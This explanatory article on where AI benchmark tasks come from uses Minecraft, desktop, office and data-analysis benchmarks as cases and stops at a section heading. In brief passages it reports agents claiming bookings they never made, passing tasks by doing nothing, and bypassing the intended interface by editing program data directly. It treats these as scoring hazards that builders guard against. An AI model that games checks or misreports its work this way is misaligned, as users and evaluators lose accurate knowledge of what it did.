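# Where benchmark tasks come from: existing suites, wikis, game data and brainstorming

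## Task sets, and four places to get tasks

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. Its builders assemble a set of tasks, give them to every system and publish how many each system completes. Researchers use the scores to compare systems and track progress, and companies quote them when they release a new model. Older benchmarks for language models consist mostly of questions with known answers. Many newer ones test agents, which are systems that work through a job in many steps by running commands, clicking through software or playing a game. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, count more than 200 agent benchmarks since 2024.

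Benchmark builders commonly get tasks from four places: earlier benchmarks, wikis and other documentation, the data inside a simulator, and brainstorming by experts or language models. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used all four to collect 3,452 tasks in the video game Minecraft. The choice of source may affect how much of a skill the benchmark covers, whether systems have already seen the answers, and how many of the tasks work.

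### What a task consists of

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria". For an agent, this means a goal, a starting state and a scoring check. If the agent books flights, the goal is the customer's request and the starting state is an airline database containing certain flights, seats and customers. The scoring check is a short program that looks for the reservation in the database afterwards, because an agent can report a booking it never made. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as final-state evaluation, in which any sequence of steps passes if it leaves the database in the correct state. Shi and colleagues also include a worked solution in their task format, and Anthropic recommends one because it proves that the task is solvable.

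Zheng and colleagues define a task by its goal alone and vary the starting state from test to test, so mining stone with a wooden pickaxe and mining stone in the rain count as the same task. Their unit is the atomic task, which has a single goal and can't be split into two or more smaller tasks in the set. For example, "Craft a wooden sword" is atomic, but "Find a melon and mine a lodestone" combines two atomic tasks.

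### The task set as a sample

A task set is the collection of tasks a benchmark uses to score AI systems. Few people care about those tasks for their own sake. A company buying a coding agent, for example, uses the score to predict how well the agent will fix the company's own bugs. According to *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a high score means little unless there is reason to think the benchmark predicts performance on related real tasks, and such reasons are rare.

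*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes the tasks in any benchmark as in effect a sample from a much larger set that could have served the same purpose. In its *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If *p* is the chance that the system solves a given task, benchmark accuracy is the mean of *p* over the *n* tasks in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the mean of *p* over all tasks in the wider universe.

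Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because it also depends on which tasks happened to be sampled. A simple estimate of its standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √*n*. For a system that passes half of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, that gives 0.5/10, or five percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. As NIST notes, two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that using a different random subset of the same pool of questions noticeably changed both accuracy and the ranking of models. On BLINK, the image benchmark it used, three percentage points amount to two or three answers.

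The formula also assumes that tasks are drawn independently, which is often not the case. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, all 150 tasks come from three public sources, and all the tasks of one type are based on the same three issues. Such a set provides less information than 150 unrelated tasks would.

Adding tasks reduces random error but does not correct a bias in the pool. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so scores on a benchmark of AIME problems would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, and adding more problems in the same style would not change that.

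Bean and colleagues also distinguish several ways of sampling tasks. Convenience sampling uses whatever dataset is readily available. Criterion sampling filters a larger collection by a rule, such as "recent articles on machine learning". In targeted sampling, builders map out the task space and deliberately pick tasks to cover it. Random sampling also starts by mapping out the task space, but the tasks are then drawn at random. Chance usually plays little part in the selection. Designers tend to want items that span a range of difficulty and have clear, verifiable answers, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), and that preference alone excludes much work whose quality is hard to check.

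### The four sources, and a fifth

The most obvious way to get tasks is reuse, which means taking them from an earlier benchmark. Shi and colleagues made Harbor-Index this way. They began with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, kept those that three leading models mostly failed, removed the ones that were faulty or too easy, and ended with 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle incomplete instructions, adapts 28 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench and 20 from another, Harness-Bench, and includes a table that traces each task to its original. A table like that is the core of a provenance record, which is a published note of where each task came from and how the builders changed it.

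Documentation includes wikis, manuals, tutorials and help forums. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, used public documentation, application tutorials and community questions and answers to identify what people want to do with their software. It kept a task only if a meaningful starting state could be set up and the final result could be checked.

Simulator data is the information that a game or other simulated environment contains about itself. Minecraft's code marks certain items as craftable, so Zheng and colleagues could write a "craft X" task for each of them, and do the same for things that a player can mine or eat. Making tasks by filling a pattern from a data table is called template generation. Builders can also use the data less mechanically. Keren and colleagues start from the tools that a simulated help desk offers its agents, such as looking up a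 flight or canceling a reservation. They sample plausible sequences of these tools and have a language model write a customer's story around each sequence.

Brainstorming doesn't require an existing list of tasks. *RoboCasa* (2024), a simulated kitchen for robots, used the language model GPT-4 to name common kitchen activities and compiled 20 of them, including brewing coffee, defrosting food and steaming vegetables. It then used GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 to propose tasks for each activity. People brainstorm tasks too, though rarely without consulting other sources. The annotators who wrote most of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long office and computer jobs, watched tutorials, read official documentation and browsed Reddit before drafting, so their tasks count as brainstormed but also draw on documentation. Mixing sources is common, and only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean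 and colleagues reviewed rely on a single one.

Many builders use another source, records of real work. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, gives agents issues from GitHub (bug reports and change requests in public software projects) and runs the project's tests on the result. Anthropic advises companies to do much the same with their own bug trackers and support queues. As with reused tasks, a model may have been trained on public records, including programmers' discussion of a bug and the repair they posted. This is less likely with a private bug tracker.

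### Ten tasks in a kitchen

To distinguish the properties of a task set that its source might affect, suppose a team wants to know whether a household robot can cook a weekday dinner. The team divides the job into five kinds of work (fetching ingredients, cutting, heating, serving and cleaning up) and writes ten tasks.

Suppose the ten tasks are to descale the kettle, sharpen a knife, fold the napkins, water the basil, label the spice jars, set the oven clock, sort the recycling, change the bulb in the extractor hood, free a jammed drawer and wind the egg timer. Diversity is how different the tasks in a set are from one another, and it is high here because no two tasks are much alike. Coverage is the share of a defined space of tasks, skills or situations that the set touches. Here it is zero out of five, because none of the tasks is part of cooking dinner.

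Now say that all ten tasks have the form "take X out of the cupboard and put it on the counter", where X is a plate, a pan, a bag of rice and so on. Diversity is low, and coverage is one in five because every task is a fetching task. But if the team only wanted to know whether the robot can handle each object in that cupboard, and the cupboard held just those ten objects, the same tasks would give full coverage. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only once the team has defined the full set it wants to cover. Real task lists contain similar groups. For example, *RoboCasa365* (2026) has separate tasks for moving an item from counter to cabinet, from drawer to counter and from sink to counter.

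Researchers do not always separate coverage from diversity. Keren and colleagues ask that a benchmark "cover the relevant task space", but one of their proposed measures of coverage is how much the tool sequences of different tasks differ, which is a measure of diversity. Results can reflect how similar a benchmark's tasks are. Shi and colleagues found that three tasks from WideSearch, a web search benchmark, rank systems almost exactly as the whole set does (a rank correlation of 0.99). Three tasks from CyberGym, a security benchmark with more varied tasks, match the full ranking less closely (0.75).

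Back in the kitchen, the team starts again with two tasks for each kind of work. One of them is "boil an egg", but the kitchen has no eggs, so the task is not valid. A valid task is one that a system can solve as stated and whose scoring accepts right solutions and rejects wrong ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides validity into two parts. Task validity requires that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and outcome validity requires that the scoring check agrees with what really happened. The paper reports that an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the airline part of τ-bench, a simulated help desk. Some customers there make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passed those tasks by doing nothing. Scoring can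 also reject correct solutions. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the test looks in one particular folder, so a correct script can fail.

The team buys some eggs, so all ten tasks are now valid, and they cover all five kinds of work. But the tasks are as simple as putting a lid on a pan, and every robot scores ten out of ten, so the set is too easy to tell the robots apart. Difficulty is how often the systems or people tested fail a valid task. Invalid tasks must be excluded because the task with the missing egg would otherwise have looked like the hardest in the set. Shi and colleagues calculate difficulty as one minus the average score over all their test runs, and warn that faulty tasks distort the figure. Task writers' own difficulty ratings are not a safe substitute. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found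 only a weak relationship between the question writers' labels and how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

Hard tasks also don't necessarily add much information. Shi and colleagues could largely predict the ranking on BigCodeBench, a difficult coding benchmark, from other benchmarks. StrongReject is much easier, but it added information that the other benchmarks didn't.

Finally, suppose the robot's makers had rehearsed these ten tasks in this very kitchen. This is contamination, which means a system's exposure, before or during the test, to the tasks, their answers or the material they were made from. The tasks are unchanged, and the test may still be good for another company's robot. Bean and colleagues point out that the exposure can be indirect, since a model may have memorised part of an answer or something closely related to it.

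### What to expect of each source

Bean and colleagues think that borrowed material limits a builder's control over the design and is more likely to have appeared in training data. Borrowed tasks may also carry over flaws, but people have had time to correct older benchmarks. For example, reviewers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, and builders can now borrow from a repaired version.

Wikis and manuals can supply the answers along with the tasks, which may make those tasks easier for a model that has read the page. *R-WoM* (2025) compared the tasks of OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, with official tutorials and documentation, and found explicit instructions for 85 tasks and none for 276. *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that public tutorials are unlikely to cover the harder parts of a job, because companies rarely publish their full working procedures.

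Tasks taken from simulator data may vary more than their wording does. A few hundred tasks of the form "Craft X" look repetitive, but crafting a clock takes different materials than crafting a stick.

Brainstormed tasks might reflect who wrote them. Keren and colleagues suspect that when tasks begin as a written scenario, the combinations of tools they exercise depend on the writer. If so, do tasks written by a language model also favor certain combinations, and is their range narrower or broader than in tasks written by a person?

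The evidence on these questions comes from builders' own records, surveys of many benchmarks, controlled experiments, contamination tests and audits of released tasks. Records and surveys show what builders did, but seldom what would have happened with another source. Experiments can isolate the effect of the source, but usually in a single environment. Contamination tests and audits find particular faults in finished benchmarks, where the effect of the source is hard to separate from the effects of the tasks' age and how carefully they were checked.

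## Builders' records: 3,452 Minecraft tasks from four sources

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a world made of blocks and turn them into tools, machines and buildings. The game has no score and no fixed story, so researchers who use it to test agents have to find the tasks themselves. Two research teams have published large sets of Minecraft tasks and explained where the tasks came from. The first set, MineDojo, was one of the sources for the second, MCU, whose team also explained what it thought was wrong with MineDojo.

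### MineDojo's 3,142 tasks

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides its tasks into two kinds. A programmatic task has a result that a program can read from the game state, such as a gold pickaxe in the player's inventory. A creative task, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", has no result that a program can easily check.

All 1,581 programmatic tasks came from templates. The agent must survive for a set number of days, obtain materials, work its way up to better tools or fight monsters. The builders turned each template into many tasks by varying the terrain, the starting inventory and the quantity required. One task, "Obtain 1 diamond", was the sole goal of an earlier Minecraft competition. The builders also used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write hints for some of the tasks. The hint for "bring a pig into Nether" (the Nether is the game's underworld)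 has four steps, beginning with finding a pig.

The 1,560 creative tasks came from three places. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 by hand. This was too slow for a large set, so they took another 1,042 ideas from YouTube tutorials, including "grow cactus up to the sky". They then showed GPT-3 a few of these tasks, asked for more, removed duplicates and kept 302. Two-thirds of the creative tasks are therefore things that players had chosen to film. *Benchmarking Suite*, a page of MineDojo's documentation, gives a total of 3,142 tasks for MineDojo, including one special task, which is to beat the game by killing the Ender Dragon.

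Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 YouTube videos, along with wiki pages and Reddit posts, for agents to learn from. They found their task ideas in tutorials from the same video collection, so an agent's training videos may show someone completing the task it is tested on.

Few researchers would want to run thousands of tasks, so the builders also picked 64 as a starting point, half programmatic and half creative. They used 12 tasks in their own experiment.

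### Faults in MineDojo's list

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found "build a nether portal" nine times among the creative tasks they reviewed for the first version of the *MCU* paper. A nether portal is an obsidian frame through which players enter the Nether. A later draft of the paper by a partly different team, *Towards Evaluating Generalist Agents* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues), lists portals as both task 699 and task 1236. The list also repeats a silverfish statue, a city with distinct districts and an automatic gold farm. YouTube is a likely source of the repeats, since many players film the same popular projects.

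Other tasks, such as a life-size Titanic and a faithful copy of the White House, are far too big for a test that gives an agent a few minutes. In the first version, Lin and colleagues called these impractical even for skilled players, whereas the later draft describes many creative tasks as unsolvable by people. The first description is more accurate. The videos that Fan and colleagues collected show players' models of the Taj Mahal and Hogwarts castle, so people can build such things if they have enough time.

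Zheng and colleagues also overstate the limits on agents when they write in the draft that agents can run only the programmatic tasks. Fan and colleagues ran four creative tasks: finding a nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. They estimated success with MineCLIP, a model they had trained to judge how well a video clip matches a written description. The weakness of the creative tasks is that this kind of scoring is less dependable than reading the state of the game.

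A milder problem with the programmatic tasks is that some differ only in the tool, such as mining stone with a wooden, stone or golden pickaxe. Zheng and colleagues argue that these all test the same skill. Another complaint is that the tasks across the whole list have no stated relation to one another, so researchers can't easily tell which abilities an agent has from the tasks it completes.

Lin and colleagues write that MineDojo has "significant redundancy" and that "a substantial fraction" of its tasks are impractical, but they give examples instead of counts. It is therefore unclear how many of the tasks a careful benchmark builder could keep.

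### How MCU collected its tasks

MCU reuses tasks from MineDojo, from a smaller benchmark called SkillForge and from earlier papers on Minecraft agents. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SkillForge as a set of 30 tasks in six groups (collect, explore, craft, tool, survive and build), with human players judging which of two attempts was better. Taking tasks from SkillForge was partly circular, because the first version of the MCU paper describes SkillForge as a selection from MCU's own tasks. The MCU and *GROOT* papers also share two authors.

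The earlier papers offered little variety. Of the 16 that Lin and colleagues list, four test only whether an agent can mine a diamond, and three more cover the game's sequence of tools and materials. The team rated the difficulty of existing benchmark tasks on six scales and found that they leaned strongly toward long tasks that need a lot of planning.

Zheng and colleagues filtered the reused tasks to remove duplicates, tasks that were too hard for human players (such as very complex buildings and automated circuits made of redstone, the game's version of wiring), and compound tasks, which combine two or more atomic ones. Removing compound tasks excludes the long tasks that earlier papers favored. Mining a diamond from an empty inventory becomes "find stone", "mine stone", "craft stone pickaxe" and about a dozen other tasks. Researchers can recombine atomic tasks with "and" or "or", but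 MCU's own compound tests choose the tasks at random. This can produce pairs like finding a melon and mining a lodestone, where doing one doesn't help with the other, so the agent has little to plan.

The Minecraft Wiki page the builders used most was the one on advancements, which are goals built into the game. Mojang, the game's developer, wrote them to steer players toward new experiences, so the builders started from a list that professionals had already edited. The list has only roughly a hundred entries, but some are compound tasks. One, A Balanced Diet, requires the player to eat every food in the game, which amounts to dozens of "eat X" tasks.

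The simulator's own data supplied tasks such as "craft X", based on whether Minecraft's code marks an item as craftable, mineable, eatable or breakable. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as comprehensive coverage of the game's elements, which is fair if coverage means combining every item with those few verbs. But a single-item pattern can't produce MCU tasks that depend on how two things interact, such as "trap a zombie with a boat" or "bring a cow into nether".

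Templates can also inflate the number of tasks. MCU ignores the choice of tool, so it avoids the problem of the three pickaxes, but it counts different objects separately. Zheng and colleagues express "chop a tree", a task from an earlier paper, as 24 atomic tasks, one for finding and one for mining each of twelve kinds of log, from oak to stripped acacia. Most players would call this one skill. "Mineable" and "breakable" may also overlap, since mining a block means breaking it.

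Language models and expert players brainstormed the remaining tasks, with help from a university Minecraft club. The builders found brainstorming most useful for open-ended, creative tasks. One such task, "Prepare a birthday present", would not be found in a table of items, and they later used it in their experiments.

The first version of Lin and colleagues' paper already reported more than 3,000 tasks but named only MineDojo, the wiki and brainstorming as examples of sources. The published version also names game data. The builders probably used templates from the start, because the first version describes the list as covering every item in the game.

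Zheng and colleagues list the four sources in the published paper and on the project's website, but don't give the number of tasks from each. In *Quick benchmark*, the documentation for the released test files, CraftJarvis (the team behind MCU) shows one folder for simple tasks and one for hard tasks, with no division by source. The only clue is the paper's remark that most tasks come from the wiki and game data, which means at least 1,727 of the 3,452. Most of those are probably template tasks, because there are so few advancements. Without a record of each task's source, outsiders can't compare the quality of tasks from different sources.

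### From a goal to a playable task

An atomic task is only a goal, so in MCU the language model GPT-4o sets up a situation where the agent can pursue it. From the goal and some worked examples, GPT-4o writes game commands that hand out items, summon animals, change the weather and so on. In the worked example for "trade for iron helmet", the agent gets a villager who trades armor and ten emeralds, twice what the trade needs. It also gets unneeded diamonds and armor stands as a distraction.

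The model's instructions include many precautions. It must supply more material than the recipe requires, because language models tend to miscount. It must not create blocks high in the sky or on top of the agent, who could suffocate, and it must not put the finished item in the agent's inventory. The instructions also include a reminder that some "craft" tasks need a furnace or a brewing stand. Minecraft's data can show that players can make a baked potato, but the agent can't make one if the model supplies a crafting table and no furnace.

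Next, the model reviews its own setup, and a bot tests it in the game. The bot runs on Mineflayer, a programming toolkit for Minecraft. If the bot can't finish the task within 60 seconds, the model receives the error and writes a new setup.

When the bot succeeds, the necessary items are present and the goal is within reach. This is weaker evidence that the task suits an agent that sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, because the bot can bypass all three. In the builders' sample script for crafting, for example, it looks up the recipe and calls a crafting function. The check also requires a task with a clear end point. A script can confirm that a clock exists, but it can't easily confirm that somebody has decorated a home, so the check is probably less useful for brainstormed tasks than for template tasks. In their draft, Zheng and colleagues put the share of solvable tasks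 at more than 95%, which could still leave up to about 170 of the 3,452 unsolvable.

The setup can also greatly change a task's difficulty. In the draft's experiments, agents averaged 85% on progress toward "sleep in bed" in the simple version and 50% in the hard one. On the project's website, Zheng and colleagues explain that the bed is outdoors in the simple version and in a furnished room in the hard one, where one agent mistook something else for the bed or walked out. Both versions have the same goal and source, so a fair comparison of difficulty between sources would also have to control for setup.

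### How the mix of sources changes a score

Suppose a builder generates 100 tasks from each of the templates "craft X", "mine X" and "eat X", then adds 25 brainstormed tasks that are all quite different from one another. The brainstormed tasks make up 7.7% of the 325 tasks. A random sample of 30 tasks will include two or three brainstormed ones on average, and about one sample in twelve will include none.

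An agent that completes every crafting, mining and eating task but fails all the brainstormed tasks scores 92%. Whether that score is reasonable depends on how many skills the template tasks involve. If crafting, mining and eating count as one skill each, the set tests 28 skills, and 25 of them appear only in the brainstormed tasks. But each of the three may involve several skills, and if each involves ten, the total is 55.

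| How the tasks count | Weight of the brainstormed tasks | Score of the agent that passes only template tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every task counts equally | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| Every skill counts equally, ten skills per verb | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Every skill counts equally, one skill per verb | 89.3% | 10.7% |

Results from MCU suggest that the mix would affect real scores too. Zheng and colleagues selected 100 tasks as a standard test, MCU-Turbo, on which the agent STEVE-1 averaged 38.4% progress on programmatic tasks and 22.6% on creative ones. Programmatic tasks correspond only roughly to template tasks, and creative tasks to brainstormed ones. If they are treated as equivalent, STEVE-1 would average 37.2% on a set with the invented example's proportions and 30.5% on an even split.

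The share of MCU's tasks that came from each source is unknown. For their largest experiment, the builders drew atomic tasks at random from the full list, so whichever source supplied most of the list probably supplied most of the test. MCU-Turbo spreads its 80 atomic tasks over ten categories, which limits how far a single template can dominate. In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues report that tasks in the same category tend to have similar difficulty ratings, and they advise picking a few tasks from each category that are as unlike one another as possible.

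### Are wiki and game-data tasks reliable?

Zheng and colleagues call their tasks "inherently reliable" because most of them come from the official wiki and game data. They add that people and scripts also checked every task. Game data does offer some assurance that a goal is possible. If Minecraft's code marks a clock as craftable, players can craft one, whereas a language model may suggest an impossible goal.

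Tasks taken from the wiki are less certain to be possible in the version of the game that MCU uses. MCU runs on version 1.16.5, released in January 2021, but the builders cite the live wiki page on advancements, which changes as Mojang updates the game. Version 1.17, for example, added axolotls and an advancement for catching one in a bucket, which is impossible in 1.16.5. The trial run in the simulator should expose such a task, so the mismatch may never have caused an error, but a link to a dated copy of the page would have removed the doubt. Game data doesn't have this problem as long as the builders read it from the version they test on.

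A valid task also needs scoring that works, which a good source does not ensure. MCU scores agents by showing frames from a video of each attempt to a vision-language model, an AI system that can interpret images. For the draft, Zheng and colleagues asked both the model and human players which of two attempts at a task was better. Their agreement, measured by F1 score (100 is perfect), was 100 for survival and exploration tasks and 85 for building, but only 73 for collecting, 62 for crafting and 58 for using tools.

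Tasks such as "mine X", "craft X" and "eat X" involve collecting, crafting and tool use. If these figures hold for the full list, scoring is least reliable on these tasks, even though their goals are the most reliable. The builders explain that crafting depends on small visual details and that the model received only one frame in thirty. MineDojo avoids this problem for its programmatic tasks by using a program to check the game state directly.

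### How many of the tasks have results

The main experiments used 35 tasks, 30 of them atomic. An experiment in an appendix used 150, 90 of them atomic, and MCU-Turbo has 80 atomic tasks and 20 compound ones. Together these include at most 200 different atomic tasks, under 6% of the list. A few more were used as components of compound tasks.

Cost is a large part of the reason. In the draft's experiments, each agent attempted every task ten times at each of three difficulty levels, so the full list would take more than 100,000 attempts per agent. The builders left another agent, GROOT, out of the 150-task experiment because it takes its instructions as a video of someone doing the task, and recording the videos would have cost too much.

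The figure of 3,452 therefore counts the tasks researchers could test, while MCU's published scores cover a much smaller range. Faults are also harder to notice in tasks that nobody runs, because people often discover a faulty task through a strange result, such as an agent passing it by doing nothing.

The agents in the main experiments date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The agents averaged between 22% and 33% across six measures, including progress, efficiency and creativity, and none of them built a nether portal.

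### A Minecraft benchmark from 2026

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has only 80 tasks but specifies how they depend on one another. Its graph links the tasks to 111 states, such as having a certain item or being in a certain place, and records what each task requires, uses up and produces. For instance, collecting logs makes it possible to craft planks. The benchmark arranges the tasks into 19 chains, 12 of which it uses for the main evaluation. Its compound tasks therefore consist of steps that lead to one another, unlike MCU's, which pair tasks at random.

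The scoring uses evidence from the game instead of a model's opinion of a video. Crafting planks counts as done when the inventory contains at least four oak planks. A shelter needs a torch, at least 60 blocks nearby and suitable light. Such rules are exact but can accept the wrong result, since a lit cave might pass as a shelter.

Song and colleagues needed related tasks because they wanted to know whether agents learn from experience. An agent first practices on one task. The builders then reset the world, empty the agent's inventory and test it on a related task, so that it keeps only its memory or whatever else it has learned. They compare its results with those after no practice, unrelated practice and the same practice in a shuffled order. Related practice brought no stable benefit. On two tool-making tests the average was lower than with no practice, though the uncertainty was large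 with only five runs per condition. MCU's builders wanted breadth, so the newer benchmark doesn't replace theirs.

MC-EvoBench still runs on Minecraft 1.16.5. Its "provenance records" cover the agent's practice and test runs, not where the task ideas came from.

The best agent in the main evaluation, STEVE-1, completed 8.4% of the planned steps. An agent that took no action and an agent that used a GPT model as its planner each completed 1.5%. Most of these agents rely on control systems from 2022 to 2024 to move around in the game, so the scores don't measure what the strongest AI models of 2026 could do.

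Chains also have a drawback when scores are low, because a run ends at the first step the agent fails and all later steps count as failures. Song and colleagues looked at 42 runs per agent that included collecting wood. The three best control systems got as far as crafting planks in 20 to 23 of those runs, and made a crafting table in at most two. Many of the 80 tasks therefore went almost untested. In MCU every task has its own starting state, so an agent that can't chop wood can still be tested on crafting a clock.

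## Builders' records: desktop, office and data-analysis tasks

Minecraft's code lists the items that players can craft, but nobody has a comparable list of the tasks people do on computers at work. Builders of desktop, office and data-analysis benchmarks therefore depend more on what people write about their work, what they say when asked about it, and earlier benchmarks. OSWorld 2.0 comes closest to comparing these sources, because its builders tried four ways of finding tasks. Most of the tasks in its predecessor came from online sources.

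### The first OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop, using programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The builders took ideas from official guides, WikiHow, online courses, YouTube and TikTok clips, and forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow. They used views and votes to judge which ideas were popular and helpful. This method finds problems that many people look up, but it is less likely to find work that people do without help or can't discuss in public.

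The set also includes 30 tasks that nobody can complete, which an agent passes by declaring them infeasible. These tasks come from users who asked about features that the software no longer had, or had never had. The builders could not have drawn them from a table of the software's actual features.

The builders found too few examples online of jobs that involve several programs, so they brainstormed them by combining existing examples or thinking of situations from daily life. Such jobs make up 101 of the 369 tasks. Another 84 came from earlier benchmarks that each dealt with one program or field, such as SheetCopilot for spreadsheets and Mind2Web for websites.

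Nine computer science students, all co-authors of the paper, spent about 1,800 hours building the set, or just under five hours per task. Collecting the examples took about 400 of those hours. Setting up a task's starting state took about an hour, and writing and testing its scoring check took about two, so finding the task was a small part of the work.

### Four ways to find a long task

By 2026 these tasks were easy for the best agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the benchmark. The tasks were also short, and the students who tested them took a median of under two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a written guide, match receipts in an email inbox to charges on a bank website, find the employee's details in an old report and react to a new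 email that arrives partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the new tasks.

A small group of trained annotators within the team brainstormed about 90% of the tasks, or roughly 97. They read tutorials and Reddit threads, tried out the software and drew on their own jobs. Each draft had to specify the instruction, input files and expected final state. The same annotators later built the environments and scoring checks for their own tasks, so they had good reason to propose ones they knew how to build.

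The tasks seem to reflect the people who wrote them, most of whom worked in a lab at the University of Hong Kong. The builders list 23 websites they made for a single workflow. At least eight concern university life, including a reimbursement portal, a course planner and an insurance site for international students. Together, research and education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks. A team of nurses or accountants would probably have brainstormed different tasks.

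Interviews with practitioners produced good candidate tasks, but the builders found that interviewing took too many resources to scale up. The interviewees were unpaid, so this presumably meant the builders' own time. The builders prepared with public job descriptions and a list of operations suggested by a language model, then asked people to describe jobs they commonly did, including the programs, input files, constraints and final product. They also asked interviewees not to share private documents or confidential information, so an interview could supply the outline of a job, but the builders still had to find or create the files.

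Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks. They asked people to describe a task, provide the input files and specify the finished product. Respondents had trouble judging how complex a task should be, and they rarely answered follow-up questions about missing context.

A language model produced many proposals quickly, but they had three recurring faults. The input files were unrealistic, and the workflows were shallow and strung together unrelated operations, much like MCU's random pairs of Minecraft tasks. The proposals also did not account for other ways of solving the task, which could let an agent earn points without doing the intended work. The builders give no counts for these faults, and they now use models only to suggest ideas.

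Comparing OSWorld with OSWorld 2.0 suggests that documentation supplies fewer complete tasks as tasks get longer. For the first benchmark, the team had to brainstorm mainly when a task involved several programs. In OSWorld 2.0, three-quarters of the tasks can involve more than one program or web service, and the team brainstormed nearly all the tasks.

### From proposal to finished task

A second annotator reviewed every brainstormed draft for feasibility, overlap with existing tasks and ambiguous scoring. The team also filtered all proposals for complexity, diversity and feasibility. A task counted as complex only if its steps depended on one another, so repeating one operation many times was not enough.

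To run the surviving proposals, the builders made their own versions of email, banking, team chat and other web services, because live websites change their layouts and block automated visitors. They filled these services with realistic records and made sure that names, dates and amounts agreed from one service to another. The builders acknowledge that some occupations are underrepresented in the tasks because their work is harder to recreate and score reliably.

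Each finished task then went through three checks. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring program. Two people who had not written the task completed it, checking that the instruction was clear and the scoring fair. Finally, several leading AI agents attempted it, and the builders searched the attempts for solutions the annotator had not expected. The builders revised tasks that failed a check and removed those that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

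One hazard was that an agent asked for the shortest walking route could pass with a driving route if the scoring program checked only the places along the way. Human testers may not reveal such a gap because they usually do the task as intended, which agents often don't. In the benchmark's published runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in 72 of 216 attempts, for example by changing a program's internal data directly.

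For the first OSWorld, two authors who had not worked on a task also tried to complete it, and the team fixed further faults during its experiments. Both benchmarks include only tasks that survived checking and repair, so tasks from different sources may look equally sound even if one source produced much worse proposals than another.

### Two task sets with source counts

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things such as delivery routes, staff shifts and power generation. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has 107 tasks in this field, of which 49 started from research papers, 29 from an earlier benchmark, 19 from operational scenarios and 10 from public data. The agent receives a written brief and several data files, and writes a program that produces a plan. A hidden scoring program checks that the plan obeys every rule and is good enough.

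The builders rejected scenarios that were mainly about prediction, simulation or open-ended advice, that needed live data, or that were hard to score. This excluded some real work in the field, whatever its source. They added business rules and constraints to the remaining scenarios, and extended the original data or filled its gaps with made-up data. They deliberately used numbers that weren't round, which avoids the problem with AIME's convenient ones. An agent then wrote a scoring program and tried to solve the task using only the public files. People reviewed the result for errors, leaked answers and shortcuts.

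A task that "comes from a paper" may therefore contain new rules and new data. The source counts show where each task began, but readers also need to know how much the builders changed it, especially when judging contamination. Training on the paper may expose a model to the general problem but not to the task's numbers.

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticDataBench*, combined 102 real data-analysis tasks from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group with 242 tasks that a language model helped generate. To decide which tasks they needed, they first listed the skills involved in data analysis. A language model broke 6,510 solutions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into steps, and the builders grouped similar steps into 433 skills, such as "Handling Missing Data".

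They used this list to choose among the company's tasks. At each step, the procedure picks the task that requires the most skills not yet covered, then marks those skills as covered. This approximates the best possible selection, which would take too much computation to find.

The method avoids near-duplicates, but the selected tasks no longer reflect how common each kind of work is. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 tasks are versions of the same loan report and the other ten are all different. A selection of ten might include a single loan report. An agent that can write only loan reports would score 10%, even though it could do 90% of the company's tasks. Such a selection is reasonable for testing breadth, but the score is a poor guide to how much of the company's work the agent could take over.

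The 102 company tasks cover 155 of the 433 skills, leaving 278 for the generated tasks to cover. To generate each task, the builders sampled a combination of skills that tend to occur together, giving less weight to skills they had already used. The language model then described suitable data, planned a workflow and wrote the task. People refined each task and added the solution and scoring method.

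The full set covers all 433 skills by design. The list of skills comes from a forum where programmers ask for help, so it may miss skills they rarely ask about. Even with the model's help, construction and labeling took more than 1,560 person-hours, or about four and a half hours per task, close to the figure for the first OSWorld. The total combines company tasks with generated ones, so we can't tell from it which kind took more work.

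### What reuse discards and adds

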